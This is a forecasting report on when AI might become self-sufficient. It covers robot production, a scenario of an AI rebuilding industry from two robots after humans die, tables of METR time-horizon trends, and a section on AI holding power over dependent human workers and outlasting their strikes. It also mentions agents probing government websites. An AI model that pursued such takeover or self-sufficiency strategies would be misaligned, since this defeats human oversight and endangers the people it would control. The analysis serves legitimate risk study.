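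AI has one advantage over the people in Lee's example, which is that one copy could pass what it learns about fixing a machine to every other copy. When a technician works out a fix, colleagues have to learn it from that person one at a time. Sharing fixes between copies would help most with identical machines and least with a transformer that is the only one of its design.

### The last 1% of each job

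Lee also expects businesses to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A simple robot bolted to a factory floor may do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, provided someone brings it the parts. Partial automation of this kind would make the economy far more productive, but the economy still could not run without people. For example, if every power line repair needed a person for the last minute, no repair could be finished without people.

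He would change his mind if humanoid robots took over a growing share of jobs, because that would mean they could do the remaining tasks too.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the leftover work. She compares this with the automation of mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, using methods that were useful for little else. Language models then learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because developers had trained them on a broad range of text. She thinks similarly broad training could teach robots mining, construction and repair, including work in obscure industries where nobody would pay for a specialized robot.

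The comparison is plausible, but language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written about almost everything, including rare subjects. Robots have no similar record of the movements involved in repairing a turbine. Developers might make up for this with robots that learn from far fewer examples, which Cotra expects AI to get better at.

### Could an AI start again from two robots?

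One participant in an online debate about AI risk argued that even a tiny number of robots would be enough. He imagined a world where everyone had died and one AI remained, as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It ran on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlled two simple robots. The robots would collect chips and panels from empty houses to run more copies of the AI, and would build more robots from salvaged parts. The AI would have decades to learn how to make new chips.

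His opponent first replied that the power grid would collapse within days and cut off the AI's electricity. This objection failed because the solar panel in the example does not depend on the grid. The opponent then agreed that an AI in this position could slowly rebuild its supply chains.

Supplying electricity seems manageable. A server with eight of today's AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts at full load. A 400-watt solar panel produces around 80 watts on average over a year, so the server would need about 125 panels and enough batteries for the night. The home solar systems on a few roofs could supply these. Such systems normally switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrician could rewire them. This assumes that a human-level AI could run on very little hardware. If it needed thousands of chips, it would also need a data centre's worth of power and cooling from the start.

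A different participant made a better objection, which was that each new robot might be less reliable and less dexterous than the one that built it. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours before it fails and takes 500 hours to build another. It can build two in its lifetime, so the population grows. If each generation lasts only 80% as long as the one before, the numbers change like this:

| Generation | Working life | New robots each one can build |
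|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 2.0 |
| 2 | 800 hours | 1.6 |
| 3 | 640 hours | 1.3 |
| 4 | 512 hours | 1.0 |
| 5 | 410 hours | 0.8 |

From the fifth generation on, robots would fail faster than they could build replacements. The AI could avoid this if it learned to make better parts before then, or if it salvaged good motors instead of making crude ones. Starting with more robots would also help, because a broken arm might end a project with only two robots, but a thousand robots in an abandoned factory could survive many accidents.

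The optimist also argued that chipmaking could be much simpler than it is now. Today's methods minimise cost, but an AI with no competitors could tolerate great inefficiency. It could draw circuits with electron beams, which are far too slow for commercial production, and compensate by filling warehouses with the machines. This weakens Lee's supply-chain argument, because an AI might not need to restart today's chip factories. Nobody has tried to build such a simplified industry, though, so it is hard to estimate how difficult that would be.

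### The route through new technology

A superintelligent AI might not need many robots. Cotra suggests it could direct people and robots in laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines. In her account, these machines might eventually resemble bacteria and copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

With rapid copying, the starting number of robots would hardly matter. Copies of a single machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would total a million tonnes after 80 doublings. At two hours per doubling, that would take less than a week, although heat and a shortage of raw materials would slow it long before then. A stock of 1,000 humanoid robots that doubled every year would reach 100 million in about 17 years.

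Critics doubt both the technology and the AI's ability to control it. *One does not simply replace the humans* points out that a microscopic machine could not hold a powerful AI, so the AI would have to direct the machines from outside. It also argues that people would notice and stop such a project before it could replace human industry, though this objection would not apply if the people were already gone.

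Tiny machines would also have to supply the AI with electricity and computing power. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* discusses several ways AI might replace human industry. It calls synthetic biology "fiendishly difficult" and finds no obvious way to make AI chips with it, but fully expects robotic factories to work. An AI that relied on synthetic biology would probably need the existing dams, transformers and data centres for some time.

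It is hard to show that this route is improbable. Living cells prove that self-copying machines are physically possible. No one has experience of minds far more capable than the best scientists, so past rates of invention are a poor guide. Progress in ordinary robotics is also a poor guide. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly such minds could discover radically new technology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably discover some eventually, but he thinks it could take decades.

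Much depends on how far reasoning can replace experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, but they expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Developing a new kind of living machine would probably need such experiments too. A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than people do, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

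Superintelligence might also arrive before self-sufficiency without being necessary for it. Cotra expects AI to surpass people at AI research first, and expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from much less data. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence first. He thinks it would then convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months. If they are right about the order, people may never find out whether human-level AI would have been enough for self-sufficiency.

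### How many people would still be needed?

Most of the practical concern about AI's dependence on people applies even if the number of people it needs never reaches zero. Cotra would like researchers to estimate how many people the current AI population depends on by examining chipmaking, power supply and the other industries it relies on, and recording what people and robots do in each. They could then track the number over time.

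The table starts from 30 million people, in line with her guess of tens of millions today, and shows how many would remain as machines took over more of their work.

| Share of the work done by machines | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 99.999% | 300 |

The 95 to 99% automation that Lee forecasts would therefore leave an AI dependent on at least 300,000 people. To reduce that number to a few thousand, machines would have to do all but one of every 10,000 hours of the original work, including the rare and awkward jobs.

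The table is based on the assumption that the remaining work can be shared evenly, but much of it is tied to particular places. Keeping one person at each of the roughly 7,300 US power plants around the clock would take 4.2 people per plant on 40-hour weeks, or about 31,000 in all. Travelling crews could cover many plants with fewer people, as they already do for small hydroelectric stations, but repairs would take longer. Abandoning most of the plants would reduce the number of workers needed much further.

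The skills of the remaining people matter too. An AI that needed 3,000 people to carry parts could replace anyone who refused, but it might find no replacements if the work required understanding the machines in chip factories.

Cotra expects a period in which no one is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient. People would still do scattered jobs, and it would be unclear which ones the AI could do in an emergency. A company could settle the question for a single site by closing a power station and its nearest repair depot to people for a year and seeing what stopped working.

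### Holding power while depending on people

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on people who could, in principle, have stopped working. These rulers have kept power because the workers were afraid, were paid, believed in the ruler or could not organise.

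The case against her view is that control of physical work is a form of power. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, argues that a strike by podcasters would change nothing, while assembly-line workers can sabotage the machines. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a broader version of this argument, in which democracy and welfare systems survive because people could otherwise withhold their labour. On this view, an AI that needed millions of workers would have to bargain with them. *One does not simply replace the humans* similarly argues that a rational AI would do better to trade with people than to fight them.

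AI Impacts adds that an AI would have to persuade everyone whose skills it needed, wherever they lived. That is much harder than persuading a small group chosen for being easy to persuade. But if it needed only 300 people with ordinary skills, it could find them among eight billion even if almost everyone refused.

Workers' power also depends on how quickly a strike takes effect. Going by Una's figures, a full walkout at the coal plants could cause blackouts the same day. If an AI ran the plants and only the line crews were human, a strike might do little until the next storm damaged the lines. The strikers would also lose electricity and water, perhaps before the AI's data centres did. National Geographic reports that most backup diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases would stop within one or two days with nobody to refuel and maintain them. An AI with its own dam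 or solar farm, and robots able to maintain it, could hold out much longer than the strikers.

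## What do forecasts of frontier models imply about dates?

Forecasts of frontier models mostly concern cognitive ability, usually only in software and AI research. Access to the controls depends on what owners, regulators, attackers and defenders do, so no trend line shows when an AI will have it. Robot production is easier to project, but the number of robots doesn't show what they can do.

### How fast the measured trends are rising

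Many forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe their growth by its doubling time. METR has estimated doubling times for software tasks, and AISI has done so for cybersecurity tasks.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 7 months |
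| METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 50% | 89 days, or about 3 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, as of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, as of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |

AISI's two cyber estimates were soon out of date because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than expected under either one. AISI could not tell whether the models had started a faster trend. Its tasks were also becoming too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

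The doubling times for software tasks seem fairly robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks, the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months.

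A forecast that counts doublings of the time horizon treats each one as equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may therefore have been easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, which makes extrapolating from today's horizons more reasonable. But the data can't show whether the same holds for tasks that take months.

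Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, gains of 14 and 16.4 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 and 3.7 months. These doubling times agree well with METR's recent figures but aren't independent evidence, because the rule is based on models that METR tested.

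### From 16 hours to a year

If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours when METR evaluated it in March 2026, the time until horizons reach a longer target is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 16 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. Reaching them would take about 14 and 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 24 and 49 months if it doubles every seven. The table also shows this calculation for the model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

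| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work at 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year of work at 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One month of work at 80% success | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One year of work at 80% success | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

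*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about METR's January update, makes a reasonable argument that the fast pace won't last. It attributes the pace partly to reinforcement learning. Developers at first used little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, it can't keep growing much faster than the total. The post therefore forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

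However, recent forecasts have often been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the older trend suggested a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, which the forecaster raised to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for the previous leader, released only two and a half months earlier.

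### Why this does not date an AI grid operator

The table shows when AI might complete long software tasks with a 50% or 80% success rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it has measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. AISI says its trends don't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

A control room needs much higher success rates. Claude Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is four minutes by a rough estimate, so it would have to double 7.5 times to reach a 12-hour shift. That would take until September 2028 if it doubled every four months, or July 2030 if it doubled every seven. Even then, an AI that worked two shifts a day would fail during one shift every 50 days on average.

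This calculation also assumes that horizons grow equally fast at every success rate, which Naam's evidence calls into question. He examined data on AI performance in research at Google and OpenAI, where models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes, respectively. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The Capabilities Index estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

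Part of this gap arises because METR measures human time by how long a generally skilled programmer needs. Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about three- or fourfold. Dispatchers are specialists in their own grid, so the shorter horizons may be a better guide to their work.

OpenAI's figures look more impressive at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours by October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate must have more than doubled in seven months. This assumes the agents attempted similar work in both months, which they may not have.

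Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Much of a dispatcher's job is monitoring too, but a dispatcher's mistakes can have worse consequences than a failed training run, such as a citywide blackout.

Developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers public models' skills in AI research. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new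 tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents may therefore keep improving quickly at making grid plans that a simulator can check. It is harder to train them to decide whether to trust a strange reading during a storm, because engineers may not know the right answer until much later.

### When there might be enough robots

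Cotra says an AI population would need millions of bodies, and Lee suggests tens of millions for a society in which an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces. Ten million is therefore a reasonable target for a rough projection.

Cotra assumed that manufacturers made about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. From that level, producing a total of ten million would take ten years if output doubled every year, and about seven if it tripled. But output is already much higher. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matched the third, Counterpoint Research's total for the year would be about 55,000. If output then multiplied by g every year, the total after k years, counting 2026 as the first, would be:

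55,000 × (gᵏ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

| Yearly growth in output | 1 million made by | 10 million made by | 100 million made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2031 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 100% (doubling) | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 200% (tripling) | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |

Counterpoint reported that robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so even tripling would be a slowdown. But a small industry can quadruple more easily than a large one. The totals also include robots that have worn out. If each robot lasted three years and output doubled every year, about seven-eighths of all the robots ever made would still be working. If output stopped growing, that share would fall each year.

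Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. In the table, output reaches 100 million within about that time if it grows by 50 to 100% a year. So Lee's view of manufacturing isn't especially pessimistic. He disagrees with Cotra mainly about whether this period has begun, because he doesn't think today's humanoids are close to such a prototype.

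Better software could settle part of that disagreement. Language models improved predictably as developers added data and computing power, which let developers plan several years ahead. There is less evidence that robots improve as predictably. Weave's laundry data and the eight-robot tests by Xiao and colleagues suggest that more data and practice help, but neither covers a wide enough range of data or computing power to show when a robot could reliably repair a line.

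Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers are making. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer by this route. Lee would expect it sooner if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good. Shipments in 2026 go some way towards meeting that condition, although he also cares about the robots' cost and how easily people can repair them.

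### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, mainly predicts when AI research will be automated. Its 2026 forecasts include *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, is about a general AI system that must pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car with a robot.

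| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
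| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system passes the site's tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never |

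Lee could accept the AI Futures Project's dates without changing his own, because an AI that automates office work still can't do physical work such as climbing a utility pole. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute disagree more deeply with Cotra, because their median date for AI that excels at desk work is more than a decade later than her date for AI that can do mental and physical work without people.

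None of these forecasts is about an AI running a power grid. The closest is from the EPRI director, who expected AI to be in wide use for grid decisions between 2026 and 2036. That forecast could be right even if people still approved those decisions.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The extrapolations above assume a steady pace of progress. Progress would accelerate if each model helped researchers build the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Some people use this term only for AI that designs its successors without human help.

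METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to see whether AI was accelerating the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

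Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

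If the whole industry began to move twice as fast in March 2026, the 50% horizon would double every two months instead of every four. It would then reach a year of work in May 2027 rather than July 2028. This probably exaggerates the effect, since the four-month estimate already includes some of the faster period.

The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

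Naam argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's longer trend, so evidence from outside Anthropic points to a much smaller acceleration.

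METR's findings were the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They now estimate that AI is speeding up progress by at least that much. Most of their simple extrapolations have AI replacing human AI researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they adjusted their full model to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, its median date was February 2027. Unlike most of the simpler methods, the full model includes the effect of AI accelerating research further.

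Other people who take these risks seriously are less certain about 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra said in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". But the magazine found that most people in the AI safety community still expected extreme risks to be a few years away.

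The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI research becoming fully automated during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the group judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group's forecasts can move by a year or more within a few months, so a utility should not plan around any single one.

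Forecasters also disagree about what level of ability to look for. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. The uncertainty is even greater for grid control, which METR's tasks don't cover.

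### How quickly factories and utilities could follow

If Lifland and colleagues are right, an AI could have the cognitive ability to do a dispatcher's job before 2028. A utility would still have to test it, connect it and persuade regulators to allow it. A trial alongside dispatchers would need a full year to include every season, even if faster AI research let it start earlier. If a suitable model came out in January 2028 and regulators took another year after the trial to change the staffing rules, the AI could take over in January 2030 at the earliest.

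Self-driving cars show how long the last improvements in reliability can take. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build vehicles and get permission in each place.

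Cotra's ten-year forecast depends on companies automating physical work at the same time as software, and on large increases in AI's general intelligence. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to build a robot economy within months. Lee thinks practical obstacles such as capital, repairs and permits would remain even with much better software. Their disagreement depends more on how quickly a superintelligent AI could overcome such obstacles than on the exact doubling time of METR's time horizons.

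An attacker doesn't have to wait for a utility's trial or a regulator's approval. How soon unauthorised control could happen depends on when models that anyone can download match the Astra models, which Haigh expects during 2027, and on how quickly utilities improve their defences.

### Whether developers' pauses last

Lifland and colleagues assumed in their 2027 forecast that nobody would substantially slow development on purpose. They also urge companies to pause, and their dates would be wrong if companies did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

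There is little sign so far of a lasting slowdown. METR found that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, but by November OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this was the first model OpenAI had released to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI may have trained it before the pause, but the pause did not delay the release of more capable models for long.

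If every developer stopped for six months, the dates in the first extrapolation would be six months later. Working at half speed for a year would have the same effect. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date when the 50% horizon reaches a year of work by 21 months, from July 2028 to April 2030. A pause would have to last nearly two years to matter as much as this uncertainty. If only one company paused, the delay would be shorter, because its competitors would continue.

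A pause in training would give utilities more time to separate their networks and practise manual operation before stronger models arrived. During the pause, manufacturers could still make robots and utilities could still test existing models, but attackers could also learn to use the models they already had.
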